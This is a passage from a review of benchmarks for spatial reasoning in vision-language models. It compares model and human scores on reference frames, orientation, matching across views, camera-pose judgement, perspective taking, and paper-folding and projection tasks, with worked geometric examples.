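| Orientation | 53.5% | 91.6% | 43% | 37.1% | 70.3% |
| Size and scale | 49.2% | 88.9% | 38% | 42.5% | 65.5% |
| Spatial navigation | 54.9% | 87.8% | 48% | 37.1% | 62.9% |
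| 3D geometry | 50.0% | 93.7% | 36% | 45.4% | 73.5% |
| **Overall** | **54.9%** | **87.6%** | **48%** | **40.9%** | **64.9%** |

The model does best on relative positioning, the category closest to the early tests, but still scores 25 points below people. The gap is smaller for depth and occlusion (which objects hide others), mainly because people do worse there. They got only half of the open questions right, so some of those questions may be ambiguous or the photographs unclear.

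Other models did better in some categories. GPT-5-mini, for example, reached 60.4% on multiple-choice orientation questions. Scores vary far more across narrower question types, from 86% for one proprietary model on how objects are stacked to 2% for one open model on object rotation. These scores are rough because some types have as few as 25 questions. But 2% is too far below the chance level of 25% to be bad luck, so the model must have been making a consistent mistake or giving answers in the wrong format.

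When Wasi and colleagues also looked at individual errors, they found that models often mixed up which object a question referred to in crowded scenes. Models also relied on an object's typical size rather than its apparent size in the picture, and missed thin or half-hidden objects. Errors became more common when a question combined several cues, such as which object was in front and which was larger. In many cases, models may be applying the right relation to the wrong object, so the low scores don't show that they misunderstand "left" or "behind".

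### Which reference frame models use

The difficulty in *SPATIALAB* comes partly from clutter, but questions about viewpoint can be hard with only two objects. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces COMFORT, a test that uses computer-generated scenes containing a basketball, a woman, and a car or another object with a clear front. The basketball appears at 36 positions around the car. In one scene, it is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of the car from the woman's, and to the right of it from the car's own.

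When the question didn't specify a viewpoint, six of the nine models, including GPT-4o, clearly favoured the camera's. The other three had no clear preference. English speakers usually favour the camera's viewpoint too, so this default is reasonable. The models' main weakness was switching to another viewpoint. When the question specified the woman's or the car's viewpoint, all nine scored close to the chance level of 50%. GPT-4o scored 78% when the question specified the camera's viewpoint.

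The default is less reasonable in some other languages. English speakers say that one ball is "behind" another if it is on the far side, while Hausa speakers tend to say it is "in front". Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o used the English convention in Hausa too.

Training data may explain why models default to the viewer's frame of reference. *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reviews datasets for teaching spatial skills and finds that this frame is the most common. People also did better with relations based on their own position than with ones based on other objects, in an experiment cited by *FoREST* (2025). But people can switch frames when they need to, and they scored 94% on *OmniSpatial*'s questions from other viewpoints.

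Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AlloEgo-VLM*, tested what this means for a simulated robot using Qwen2.5-VL. The robot had ten attempts at each instruction, such as "find the plant right of the sofa". It failed all ten when the sofa faced it, but succeeded in all ten with a wheelchair that faced away, where the camera's left and right match the wheelchair's own. When the sofa instruction included "from your perspective", the robot succeeded nine times.

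Under the scoring rules, "right of the sofa" meant the sofa's own right, while many English speakers would mean the viewer's. The zero could therefore reflect a different convention rather than an inability to switch. However, a longer prompt that explained the reference frames raised the score to only one success in ten. Fine-tuning raised it to ten in ten, but the success rate with the wheelchair then fell to five in ten.

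The *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026) reports that RoboBrain2.5 used the camera's frame by default and did not reliably switch frames even when the prompt explained how to convert directions between them.

Some newer models are better at combining relations from different frames. On *SATURN* (2026), which tests this, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 29.8%, compared with 18.8% for guessing. A model's generation seems to matter more than its size. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B matched Gemini, while the much larger but older Qwen3-VL-235B scored 26.4%.

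### Judging which way an object faces

A model has to determine which way an object faces before it can use the object's own frame of reference. In *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on DORI, a benchmark of 33,656 multiple-choice questions about orientation. A coarse question might ask whether a car faces toward or away from the camera, and a fine one might ask for its angle. The best scores were 54.2% on coarse questions and 45.0% on fine ones.

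The prompts mark the relevant objects with boxes and define the reference frame, so clutter and ambiguous wording are unlikely to be the main cause. But these averages include questions about rotating objects, on which models did considerably worse than on static poses, so the averages probably understate how well models judge which way an object faces.

*Show, Don't Tell* (2026) later reported a higher score for GPT-5.4, 67.5% on orientation, while people scored 92.5%.

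### Which relations are near saturation

*Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) provides some of the clearest recent evidence of saturation. It includes 500 questions about 20 scanned real scenes. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on height, 93% on relative position and 92% on depth. The much older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99%, 92% and 98%, so these questions no longer separate newer models from older ones.

On questions about exact distance, however, GPT-6 Astra got 27% right, and no model got more than 34%. An answer counted as right only if it was within 10% of the true distance, or within 10 centimetres for short distances. The results include no human score, but people would probably miss this target often too, as they did on *SpaceDG*'s numerical questions.

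Other recent tests show that models can still make errors on even basic relations. In *Show, Don't Tell*, GPT-5.4 scored 77% on depth and 43% on relations between objects, while people scored 100% and 89%. The 43% appears to come from only about 35 questions, which would give a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 59%, still far below the human score. On *SpatialChain* (2026), whose test questions lean toward complex cases, Claude 4.6 scored 76% on "left of" and 83% on "right of", with more than 300 examples of each.

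Models score near the maximum on left and right, above and below, and nearer and farther when the objects are easy to pick out and the question uses the camera's frame of reference. They still have room to improve on the same relations in crowded scenes or complex questions. They remain well below people at judging which way objects face and at using any frame of reference other than the camera's. It is unclear how well they judge "inside" and "touching", because the benchmarks' main results don't report these relations separately.

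## Matching and combining different views

Two photographs of the same kitchen each show things the other leaves out. To combine them, a viewer has to work out how they fit together, which can take four skills.

| Skill | The question it answers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| View correspondence | Which points or objects in one photograph are the same as those in the other? | Recognizing things from a new angle |
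| Camera-pose judgement | How did the camera move and turn between the photographs? | Several correct matches |
| Perspective taking | What does the scene look like from another position? | Where the objects are, and the pose (position and direction) of the new viewpoint |
| Building one layout | Where is everything, in a single reference frame? | Correct matches and the pose of every camera |

### A cup, a book and three cameras

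Suppose a plan of a room has north at the top, east to the right, and distances in metres. A cup stands at (−1, 2) and a book at (1, 2). Both objects are 2 metres ahead of a camera at (0, 0) facing north, with the cup 1 metre to its left and the book 1 metre to its right.

To find what any other camera sees, subtract the camera's position c from the object's position p. Then measure how far the result extends in the direction the camera faces (f) and how far it extends to the camera's right (r):

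depth = (p − c) · f

sideways = (p − c) · r

The dot means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. A negative sideways value means the object is to the left.

| Camera | f | r | Cup: depth, sideways | Book: depth, sideways | What the camera sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), facing north | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2, −1 | 2, 1 | Cup to the left of the book |
| (0, 4), facing south | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | 2, 1 | 2, −1 | Cup to the right of the book |
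| (3, 2), facing west | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 4, 0 | 2, 0 | Cup directly behind the book |

Working out the last column from the plan is perspective taking. Camera-pose judgement is the reverse calculation. Suppose a viewer can tell from the second photograph that both objects are 2 metres in front of the camera, with the cup 1 metre to the right of centre and the book 1 metre to the left. The cup is then 2 metres to the right of the book from the camera's viewpoint, and the plan shows it 2 metres west of the book. West is therefore on the camera's right, so the camera faces south and stands at (0, 4).

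This only works if the viewer knows which object is which. If the objects were two identical cups and the viewer mixed them up, the same reasoning would put the camera at (0, 0) facing north, as if it had never moved. The mistake would then affect where the viewer places other objects. If another photograph shows the book and a lamp but not the cup, the viewer can place the lamp relative to the cup only by also placing the camera that took that photograph on the plan, and an error in placing the camera would misplace the lamp.

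The order of the skills isn't strict, though. A question can describe a new viewpoint in words, so perspective taking sometimes needs only one photograph and no matching. Knowing the camera's pose also makes matching easier, because it narrows where to look in the second photograph.

### Matching points and objects

*Eliciting Complex Spatial Reasoning in MLLMs through Wide-Baseline Matching* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests view correspondence directly with its benchmark, ReasonMatch-Bench, which has 2,810 pairs of images with numbered points marked on each image. The model lists which numbers match between the two images, or answers that a point has no match. The main score is F1, which combines the share of the model's matches that are right with the share of true matches it found.

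On 90 of the pairs with the largest changes of view, people scored 84.0 and the best existing model, GPT-5-mini, scored 37.2. People did much worse on close-ups of single objects (62.1) than on footage of homes (94.7), probably because an isolated object lacks the landmarks a room provides. GPT-5-mini also did worse on the close-ups (25.8) than on the homes (49.7).

GPT-5-mini did better on the full benchmark, scoring 57.9. On indoor scenes, it scored 68.2 when every marked point had a match, but 47.0 when both images also contained points with no match. It therefore had trouble both finding visible matches and recognizing when a point was hidden or out of frame. All the existing models in the human comparison date from 2025, so the gap may be smaller for newer ones.

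Zhong and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL models often reached the right match in their chain of thought but gave a different one in the final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the marked points accurately, but not specifically enough to distinguish them. For example, "white wall region" fits many points in a room.

Zhong and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-VL-8B by rewarding it for correct matches, which raised its score on the full benchmark from 27.5 to 70.5, higher than any other model they tested. On the 90 hard pairs it scored 52.0, still 32 points below humans.

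A viewer who can match objects across views should also notice when one has changed in a way that camera movement can't explain. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash, 2026) tested this with 615 pairs of realistic computer-generated interiors. The researchers started with three views of a room, erased an object from the second view, and pasted in the same object as it appeared in the third. A chair, for example, might then appear to have turned differently from the rest of the room. Letters marked the objects in the first view, and the task was to name the one that didn't fit.

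People answered correctly 84.8% of the time, while GPT-5, the best model, scored 34.2%. Guessing would give 7.9% because there were usually many labelled objects, so GPT-5 closed about a third of the gap between chance and the human score. It did no better with more reasoning, scoring 31.4% at medium effort and 30.2% at high effort, although these drops could be due to chance. Most models did substantially better with distant objects than with close ones, in some cases by more than 15 points, while people did about equally well with both.

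This test doesn't isolate matching completely. Some of the pasted objects were physically impossible, such as a chair with two legs in the air, and a viewer could spot those from the second image alone. People may have used such clues more than models did.

*OneScene-Bench* separates questions that require matching from similar ones that don't. In its counting task, a model sees two photographs of a real scene and says how many objects of some kind there are in total. If both photographs show chairs A, B and C, the model can count the chairs in either one. But if one shows A, B and C and the other shows B, C and D, there are four chairs. Counting the chairs in one photograph gives three and adding the two counts gives six, so the model has to recognize that B and C appear in both.

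All twelve models did much worse when each photograph showed something the other didn't. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 81.5% to 50.0%, GPT-5.5 from 70.0% to 38.5%, and the weakest model, Phi-4, from 54.0% to 4.5%. These scenes may also contain more objects, which would make them harder to count anyway. But there is direct evidence that LLaVA-OneVision-2 used a shortcut, because 62% of the time it gave the larger of its two single-photograph counts, which could never be the right total.

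In another task, an image generator added an object to one of the two photographs, and the models had to judge whether the pair was still compatible. The pair was incompatible if the other camera could see the spot where the object was added, and compatible if it couldn't. The models were right 47.0% to 55.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two of them called every pair compatible.

Most of the models did far better when asked which of two objects was closer to a third, with GPT-5.5 scoring 92.7%. But general knowledge helps with such questions, and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 63.7% on them without any images. The main results include no human scores, so they show which tasks are hard for models but not how models compare with people.

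### Finding the altered view among four

*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SSoN, a benchmark of 1,000 questions about virtual indoor scenes. Each question has four images. Three show the same room from different positions, and the fourth shows the room after an edit. The model has to pick out the edited image and explain what is wrong. The edit swaps two objects, moves or rotates an object, mirrors the room, deletes an object, or changes a detail such as a colour. The benchmark uses four images because, with only two that disagreed, there would be no way to tell which was accurate.

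Looking for differences isn't enough, because an unchanged view can also seem to be missing something. In one example, two images have no basketball. The altered one clearly shows the spot where the ball should be, while in the other that spot is out of frame.

Reviewers checked that the evidence for each edit was visible in the altered image and in at least two of the others. A reviewer new to the question then answered it before seeing the solution, and the team rejected ambiguous questions. The team also tried picking the image whose vision-encoder features were least similar to those of the other three. With 17 encoders, this method found the altered image only 16.9% to 21.7% of the time, below the chance level of 25%, so the altered image doesn't stand out by its general appearance.

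Ten adults answered 100 questions each and were right 83.3% of the time. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 39.7%, about a quarter of the way from chance to the human score. The other five models scored below chance: GPT-5.6 Sol Pro 24.2%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 20.6%, Claude Fable 5 19.3%, Gemini 3.6 Flash 18.7% and Grok 4.5 14.3%. Scores can fall below chance because the misleading views lead models to wrong answers.

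| Edit | Questions | GPT-6 Astra Pro: right answer | GPT-6 Astra Pro: right answer and valid explanation | People: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two objects | 101 | 92.1% | 85.1% | 97.0% |
| Change a detail | 101 | 83.2% | 78.2% | 97.0% |
| Mirror the room | 101 | 64.4% | 56.4% | 95.0% |
| Delete an object | 101 | 61.4% | 57.4% | 98.0% |
| Move an object | 250 | 27.2% | 20.4% | 71.6% |
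| Rotate an object | 346 | 7.2% | 5.2% | 76.0% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **39.7%** | **34.9%** | **83.3%** |

GPT-6 Astra Pro nearly matched people on swaps but almost always failed on rotations. When the camera moves, every object appears at a different angle and in a different place in the picture, so a viewer has to allow for the camera's movement to tell whether an object itself has turned or moved. A swapped or recoloured object is easier to notice without making that adjustment.

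The overall gap depends heavily on the mix of edits, since moves and rotations make up 60% of the questions. If all six types of edit counted equally, GPT-6 Astra Pro would score about 56% and people about 89%, a gap of 33 points instead of 44. Cao and colleagues also designed the misleading views after studying the errors of the other five models, so the benchmark is useful for exposing a weakness but not for estimating how often models would fail on ordinary sets of photographs.

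An earlier trial on 100 questions replaced the misleading view with a clear frontal one. GPT-6 Astra Pro then got every swap and deletion right, and nearly every change of detail. Its score on moves rose from below 30% to above 60%. So the model could usually see the edit when one image showed it clearly, but had trouble when it had to combine evidence from awkward angles.

The six models made 1,368 correct choices, but 404 of the explanations they gave for them, or about 30%, didn't support the answer. Some described a change that wasn't there, and others were too vague to judge. Human graders checked the explanations after AI models did an initial screening. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest score on rotations, 9.5%, but this fell to 1.2% when a valid explanation was also required. People only had to choose an image, so the fair comparison with their 83.3% is the model's 39.7% for choices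 alone, not its 34.9% with valid explanations.

Cao and colleagues then tried several kinds of help on 100 of the questions.

| Help given | Right answer | Right answer and valid explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 24% | 12% |
| Advice on how to compare views | 40% | 23% |
| The advice, plus an instruction to describe the scene first | 37% | 29% |
| A list of the six possible edits | 44% | 32% |
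| The advice and the list | 48% | 34% |
| Tools for building a 3D reconstruction | 47% | 34% |
| The advice, plus the true camera parameters | 61% | 48% |

The first row makes the help look more effective than it was. Cao and colleagues chose the questions so that GPT-6 Astra Pro had originally got 76 of them wrong, and it would probably have got some of those right on a second try without help. Comparing the other rows with each other avoids most of this problem.

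The camera parameters, which give each camera's position, direction and lens settings, helped the most. Compared with the advice alone, they raised the score on moved objects from 20% to 70%, and all 14 correct answers had valid explanations. This fits the idea that the model has difficulty working out the camera's position and direction, but can use them fairly well once they are provided. The parameters helped less with rotated objects, where the score rose from 17% to 39%, and not at all with mirrored rooms. Each type of edit had only 12 to 20 questions, so these figures are rough.

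GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, built a sparse 3D model of the room and inspected it from each camera's position, but it had to estimate the camera parameters because it didn't have the true ones. It got 9 of 12 deletions right, but only 3 of 20 moves and 3 of 18 rotations. A reconstruction based on poor camera estimates would do badly on moves and rotations.

Fine-tuning improved a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On 201 questions about rooms it had not trained on, its score rose from 21.9% to 33.3% after training on the answers, and to 41.8% after training on explanations as well. Always choosing the most common letter would score 29.4%, so the smaller gain is less impressive than it looks. The benefit of adding explanations came mostly from rotations, and the difference between the two training methods could be due to chance (p = 0.064). When the images for each question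 were shown in four different orders, the better model got all four versions right on only 11.9% of questions.

### Judging how the camera moved

SSoN tests camera-pose judgement only indirectly, but VRRPI-Bench, by Deng and colleagues, tests it directly with pairs of video frames from real rooms. Between the frames, the camera has moved around an object that stays near the centre of the picture. The model chooses between two descriptions of the movement, such as moving left while turning right or the reverse. The score is an F1 averaged over the two answers, and guessing gives 0.50.

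People scored 0.91. GPT-5 scored 0.66 on one set of rooms and 0.64 on another, and no other model averaged more than 0.51 on either. The human score comes from 25 graduate students and only 40 pairs. But the images clearly contain enough information, because LoFTR, a specialized program for matching points, scored 0.99 and 0.92 when combined with a standard geometric calculation of the pose.

Deng and colleagues also swapped the order of the frames, which reverses the correct answer. GPT-5 reversed its answer 59.7% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

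GPT-5 did much better when the camera made only one simple movement, averaging 0.90. A simple rule may explain the difference. If everything in the picture shifts right, the camera must have moved or turned left. The rule works for many single movements but fails when the camera moves left while turning right to keep an object centred. Nearby things then shift right while distant things shift left, so the viewer has to take depth into account.

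The rule also fails when the camera rolls, which rotates the whole picture. GPT-5 scored 0.46 on roll, slightly below chance. Models also did relatively poorly when the camera moved forwards or backwards, which makes objects look larger or smaller instead of shifting them all in one direction.

*Seeing from Another Perspective* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar problem with more cameras. Its All-Angles Bench has 2,132 questions about 90 real scenes, such as a basketball game filmed from several sides. Some questions ask for the clockwise order of four cameras around the scene. In a subset of 250 questions given to both people and models, people got 88.9% of the camera-order questions right, while the best of five models got 33.3%, about what guessing among three options would give.

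Judging by the percentages, only 18 of the 250 questions were about camera pose, so the human score on them is uncertain. The full benchmark has roughly ten times as many camera-pose questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 34.1% on those, and SpaceR, a model trained specifically for spatial questions, scored 51.1%. Across all six types of question in the 250-question subset, people scored 82.0% and the best model 59.6%, so camera pose was unusually hard for models.

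### Seeing from somewhere else

*SpinBench* builds up to perspective taking through simpler tasks, such as recognizing a car from another angle or telling which way an object has turned. It has 2,739 questions in 51 subtypes. GPT-5 scored highest overall of the 43 models, at 78.5%, compared with 91.2% for people.

That 13-point gap covers both tasks that models have nearly mastered and tasks on which they do little better than guessing. Several models were almost perfect at picking out the one image that showed a different car, a simple form of view correspondence. The table gives scores for perspective taking on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In some versions of the perspective-taking task, the question also states how the objects are arranged in the original view.

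| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation seen from the back, arrangement stated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Relation seen from the back, arrangement not stated | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Relation seen from the side, arrangement stated | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Relation seen from the side, arrangement not stated | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Choosing the image that shows the scene from a new position | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

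The example of the cup and the book helps explain the difference between back and side views. Moving from (0, 0) to the back, at (0, 4), only swaps left with right and near with far, so a model can answer by giving the opposite word. From the side, at (3, 2), left–right relations become near–far ones and vice versa, so a model has to work out which direction turns into which.

Both models did better on the side view when told the arrangement, but still did far worse than people. They therefore had trouble with the change of viewpoint itself, in addition to any trouble reading the picture.

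Many models also had a bias towards the camera's viewpoint. In one task, a person's head turns between two photographs, and the model must say which way it turned, from either the viewer's perspective or the person's. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.94 for the viewer's perspective and −0.66 for the person's. A score that far below chance means it usually answered from the viewer's perspective when asked for the person's. GPT-5's scores were more balanced, at 0.63 and 0.55.

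People also found this task confusing, but their bias was the opposite of the models'. They scored 0.61 for the person's perspective and only 0.25 for the viewer's, well below both models' scores. Human performance is therefore a poor standard for this question, although people did far better than models on most of the other perspective tasks.

*SpinBench* also compares how long people took with how often models were right. Models tended to do worse on the subtypes that took people longer, with a correlation of −0.54, so human response time accounts for about 29% of the variation in the models' average accuracy. Some of the difficulty seems to be common to people and models, but this doesn't show that they solve the problems in the same way. For example, some subtypes have more images to compare, which could slow people down and lead models to make errors.

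### Combining views into one layout

The questions in *MMSI-Bench* usually require several of these skills at once. Six researchers in 3D vision spent more than 300 hours writing its 1,000 multiple-choice questions about real photographs, and they designed each question so that no single image is enough to answer it. A question might ask where the kitchen is relative to a camera whose photo doesn't show it. Most questions use two images, but those that require several steps of reasoning can use up to ten.

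People scored 97.2% when the benchmark appeared in May 2025. OpenAI's o3 was the best of the 34 models, with 41.0%, followed by GPT-4.5 with 40.3%. The best open model scored 30.7%, and guessing would give 25%. The margin by which o3 beat guessing was about 22% of the human margin. It was most accurate at placing a camera relative to a part of the building (62.6%) and much less accurate at judging how a camera had moved (31.1%).

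This gap may be wider because the researchers deliberately wrote questions they expected to be hard for models and capped answers at 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some long chains of thought. These models are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

The researchers wrote out the reasoning behind each right answer, and used it to sort the models' mistakes into four types:

- Grounding errors, such as identifying the wrong object or misjudging where it is in an image.
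- Overlap-matching and scene-reconstruction errors, in which the model fails to connect the parts of the scene that the images share.
- Situation-transformation errors, in which it makes a mistake when changing from one viewpoint or reference frame to another.
- Spatial-logic errors, in which it draws a false conclusion from relations it has already worked out.

In the cup-and-book example, mistaking the book for a box would be a grounding error, and treating the cup in the second photograph as a new cup would be a matching error. Assuming that the cup stays on the left when the camera moves to (0, 4) would be a transformation error.

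MindCube tests whether a model can keep track of a scene from a few views, including objects that are out of sight in some views. In its questions, the camera turns on the spot, moves around a group of objects, or looks at objects from among them. People score about 95%. Zhong and colleagues report 38.8% for the older GPT-4o and 40.0% for the small Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B did best when the camera turned on the spot (53.2%), which requires tracking only a change of direction, and worst when it moved around the objects (34.3%).

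Asking a model to draw a scene can show more directly where its layout goes wrong. Yeh and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to place the people, objects and cameras from two views on a 10-by-10 grid. Both models laid out a single view reasonably well but struggled to line up the two cameras. In one example, GPT-4o concluded that a man would appear to walk left in the second view, while Gemini concluded he would walk right.

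### Which step breaks first

Yeh and colleagues looked for the earliest serious error in each wrong answer that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave on All-Angles Bench. In most cases, the model either failed to recognize the same person or object in different views, or matched them but misjudged the spatial relationship between the cameras and the scene. Errors about a single view and misunderstandings of the question were less common.

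A counting experiment suggests that missed matches between views cause many of the wrong answers. When some of the people in a scene appeared in only one of the views, GPT-4o counted them correctly 41.8% of the time. Instructions to describe each person and match them across views raised this to 61.8%, and visual markers linking the same things in different images raised it to 67.3%. The markers also helped two open models, by 9 and 14.5 points. However, the markers improved GPT-4o's results by 14.5 points even when one view showed everyone, so they must have made counting easier in other ways too.

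Deng and colleagues tested the steps separately. They asked models how an object's position changed between two photographs, which requires finding the object in both. Most models scored close to the chance level of 28%, but GPT-5 got nearly all the questions right. Telling models which object to track helped some mid-range models most, as one would expect if they had trouble matching the object between photographs.

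The researchers then told the models how the object had shifted and asked how the camera had moved. This removed the need for matching, but most models still didn't conclude that the camera had moved the opposite way. When the prompt also stated that the camera moves opposite to the object's shift, GPT-5 was almost perfect. It could apply the rule in words, though it often misjudged the camera's movement from the photographs alone.

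The training by Zhong and colleagues also suggests that matching isn't the only obstacle. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's matching score by 43 points but its MindCube score by only 3.5, to 43.5%. If poor matching had been the model's main problem on MindCube, its score there would probably have risen more, although the matching skill may not have carried over to a different kind of question.

Most of the models tested fail first at matching the same things across views, at least when objects look alike or the viewpoint changes a lot. The strongest models can usually match whole, distinctive objects, and their first serious difficulty is working out how the camera moved. The evidence for that difficulty is weaker, since it comes mainly from GPT-5's results in Deng and colleagues' tests and from GPT-6 Astra Pro's improvement when it received the true camera parameters. Even with those parameters, GPT-6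 Astra Pro missed 11 of the 18 rotated objects, so camera pose can't be the only thing it gets wrong.

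## Rotation, folding, unfolding and projection

In questions with several photographs, the scene usually stays the same and the camera moves. In rotation, folding and projection tasks, the test-taker instead works out how one object looks after a change. The table defines four such changes, with x pointing right and z pointing up. The y axis points towards the top of a flat sheet or, for a solid, away from the viewer.

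| Operation | What happens | Rule for each point |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | The whole object turns through an angle θ around an axis | Around the vertical axis: (x, y, z) → (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z) |
| Folding | The part of a sheet on one side of a crease flips over onto the other side | Crease at x = a: points with x > a → (2a − x, y) |
| Unfolding | The layers flip back, starting with the last fold | The same reflection, for the layers that the fold moved |
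| Projection | The solid flattens along the direction of view | Front view: (x, y, z) → (x, z). Side view: (y, z). Top view: (x, y) |

Rotation keeps all distances the same and never turns an object into its mirror image. A paper fold is a half-turn around the crease, which looks like a reflection from above. When a flat pattern, or net, folds into a cube, each face makes only a quarter-turn around the edge it shares with its neighbour. Unfolding also includes the reverse task of working out which net folds into a given solid.

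### Where the holes go

A square sheet has opposite corners at (0, 0) and (4, 4). If you fold the right half over the left at x = 2, then the top half over the bottom at y = 2, you can punch a hole through all four layers at (1, 1). Unfolding the sheet reflects the hole across each crease in turn, which gives holes at (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3).

If the hole is a triangle pointing right, its direction matters too. Reflecting it across y = 2 leaves it pointing right, but reflecting it across x = 2 makes it point left. The holes at (1, 1) and (1, 3) therefore point right, and the ones at (3, 1) and (3, 3) point left.

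One punch through a sheet folded twice can leave fewer than four holes. Suppose the first fold brings the bottom-right corner up to the top-left corner, along the diagonal, and the second brings the bottom half up at y = 2. A punch at (1, 2.5) goes through four layers and leaves holes at (1, 2.5), (1, 1.5), (2.5, 1) and (1.5, 1). A punch at (3, 3.5) goes through only two, because the second fold brought no paper to that spot. It leaves holes at (3, 3.5) and (3.5, 3), so doubling the number of holes for each fold gives the wrong count here.

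### Different solids with the same silhouettes

Projection discards depth, so different solids can look the same from every standard direction. Suppose two solids are built from columns of blocks on a 2-by-2 grid. The first has six blocks, with columns of height 2 and 1 in the back row and 1 and 2 in the front row. The second has eight blocks, in four columns of height 2. From the front, both silhouettes are two blocks wide and two high, because each solid has a column of height 2 on both the left and the right. The silhouettes also match from the side, for the same reason, and from above, because both solids cover the whole grid.

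Seven arrangements of one- and two-block columns have these three silhouettes, so if a question asks how many blocks there are and includes only the silhouettes, the answer could be six, seven or eight. Drawing the visible edges would help, since an edge appears wherever a short column stands in front of a tall one.

A question that starts from the solid can also be flawed. If the test-maker shows the six-block solid, asks for its front silhouette, and creates a wrong option by adding two blocks to the solid, the silhouette in that option may be identical to the correct one.

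Benchmark designers have to exclude ambiguous questions. In *Spatial-DISE*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) had reviewers check that every generated question had only one right answer. In *PURESPACE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues used only top views in their projection task because front and side views can be ambiguous. They also discarded wrong options that were too similar to the right one in a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

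### Predicting and planning folds

People taking the Paper Folding Test can eliminate answer options without working out the whole answer. *MentalBlackboard* (Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues, 2026) removes the options, so a model has to list every hole in the opened sheet, with its shape, size, location and direction. Problems have up to four folds, and some also rotate the folded sheet by 90°, 180° or 270° between folds or before the punch.

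In early trials, models often misjudged where a hole was and which way it pointed, so the researchers stated the punched hole's properties in the prompt and numbered the sheet's 32 triangles. Models still had to follow the folds from a video, a series of images or a text grid.

The benchmark has two main tasks. In prediction, the model works out the holes from the folds. In planning, it sees the opened sheet and must find a sequence of folds and up to two punches that would produce it. Yilmaz and colleagues ran each plan in a simulator, so any plan that gave the right holes counted as correct.

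A third task tests whether models can transfer spatial information without working through the unfolding. The model sees a sheet folded, punched and opened. It then sees the same folds with a hole that differs in one property, such as its location, and must work out the new result by comparing the two cases.

| Task | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from video | 8.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
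| Prediction from images | 10.5% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Prediction from text | 25.1% | 17.5% | 3.2% |
| Planning | 9.5% | 10.0% | 2.3% |
| Transfer | 71.6% | about 63% | 59.6% |

All three models date from 2025. The scores use exact match, so one hole with the wrong direction makes the whole answer wrong. Yilmaz and colleagues also calculated a partial score, with M as the number of holes the model got completely right, G as the true number and P as the number it listed:

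partial score = M / (G + max(0, P − G))

If a sheet has four holes and a model lists six, three of them correct, its partial score is 3 / (4 + 2) = 50%. On text problems, o3's partial score was 47.1%, almost twice its exact-match score.

The text version leaves out the direction of the holes, which inflates its advantage over images. When the researchers ignored direction in all three formats, o3 scored 15.9% on video, 19.0% on images and 25.1% on text. Claude Opus 4.1's scores varied more by format, at 2.9%, 4.4% and 17.5%.

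The transfer problems also have at most two steps, fewer than most prediction problems. On prediction problems of the same lengths, o3 scored 21.7% from images, still about 50 points below its transfer score. It could therefore follow the properties of holes from picture to picture fairly well, but had much more trouble reversing a fold.

Two kinds of error stand out in the video problems, the first involving symmetry. With a single vertical or horizontal fold, o3 described the unfolding correctly 100% and 91% of the time, respectively, but its full answer was right only 56% and 41% of the time, mostly because it got the direction of a hole wrong. With a single diagonal fold, it described the unfolding correctly just 6% of the time and never got the full answer right. The second error was adding holes where there was no second layer of paper, as in the diagonal example above. o3 did this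 in 13% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.1 in 17%.

Rotating a folded sheet changes the direction in which it unfolds. If someone folds the top half down and then turns the sheet a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the crease becomes vertical and the flap opens from right to left instead of upwards. When the sheet was rotated after a single fold, o3's accuracy at describing the unfolding fell from 91% to 29% for horizontal folds and from 100% to 38% for vertical ones.

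In the planning task, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 23% of the one-fold problems and none of the four-fold ones. About three-quarters of both its plans and o3's produced too few holes. Some plans used fewer folds than the prompt required, some included physically impossible folds, and some punched the paper where it was only one layer thick.

People scored 75% on every task they took, but the human test was small and easy. It used only problems with one or two steps, and each score comes from 16 answers by Mechanical Turk workers. The Wilson interval for 12 right answers out of 16 runs from 51% to 90%. On problems of the same lengths, o3 scored 16.7% from video, 40.6% from text and 14.5% in planning. These scores are all below the interval, so o3 did worse than people, though the size of the gap is uncertain. There is no human score for the longer problems that produced most of the headline results.

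### The same operations in multiple choice

Two multiple-choice benchmarks from 2025 cover all four operations. *SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) has 1,180 problems, most of them generated by programs, so models are unlikely to have seen those in training. People averaged 82.5%, and the best of 27 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 44.7%. Huang and colleagues took about half of their 559 questions from existing sources, such as school entrance exams and employers' aptitude tests, and generated the rest. The 54 people they tested averaged 76.8%, and the best of 28 models, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking, scored 42.0%.

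The table shows the best score that any model achieved on each task. "Distance covered" is the chance-corrected share, with chance at 25%.

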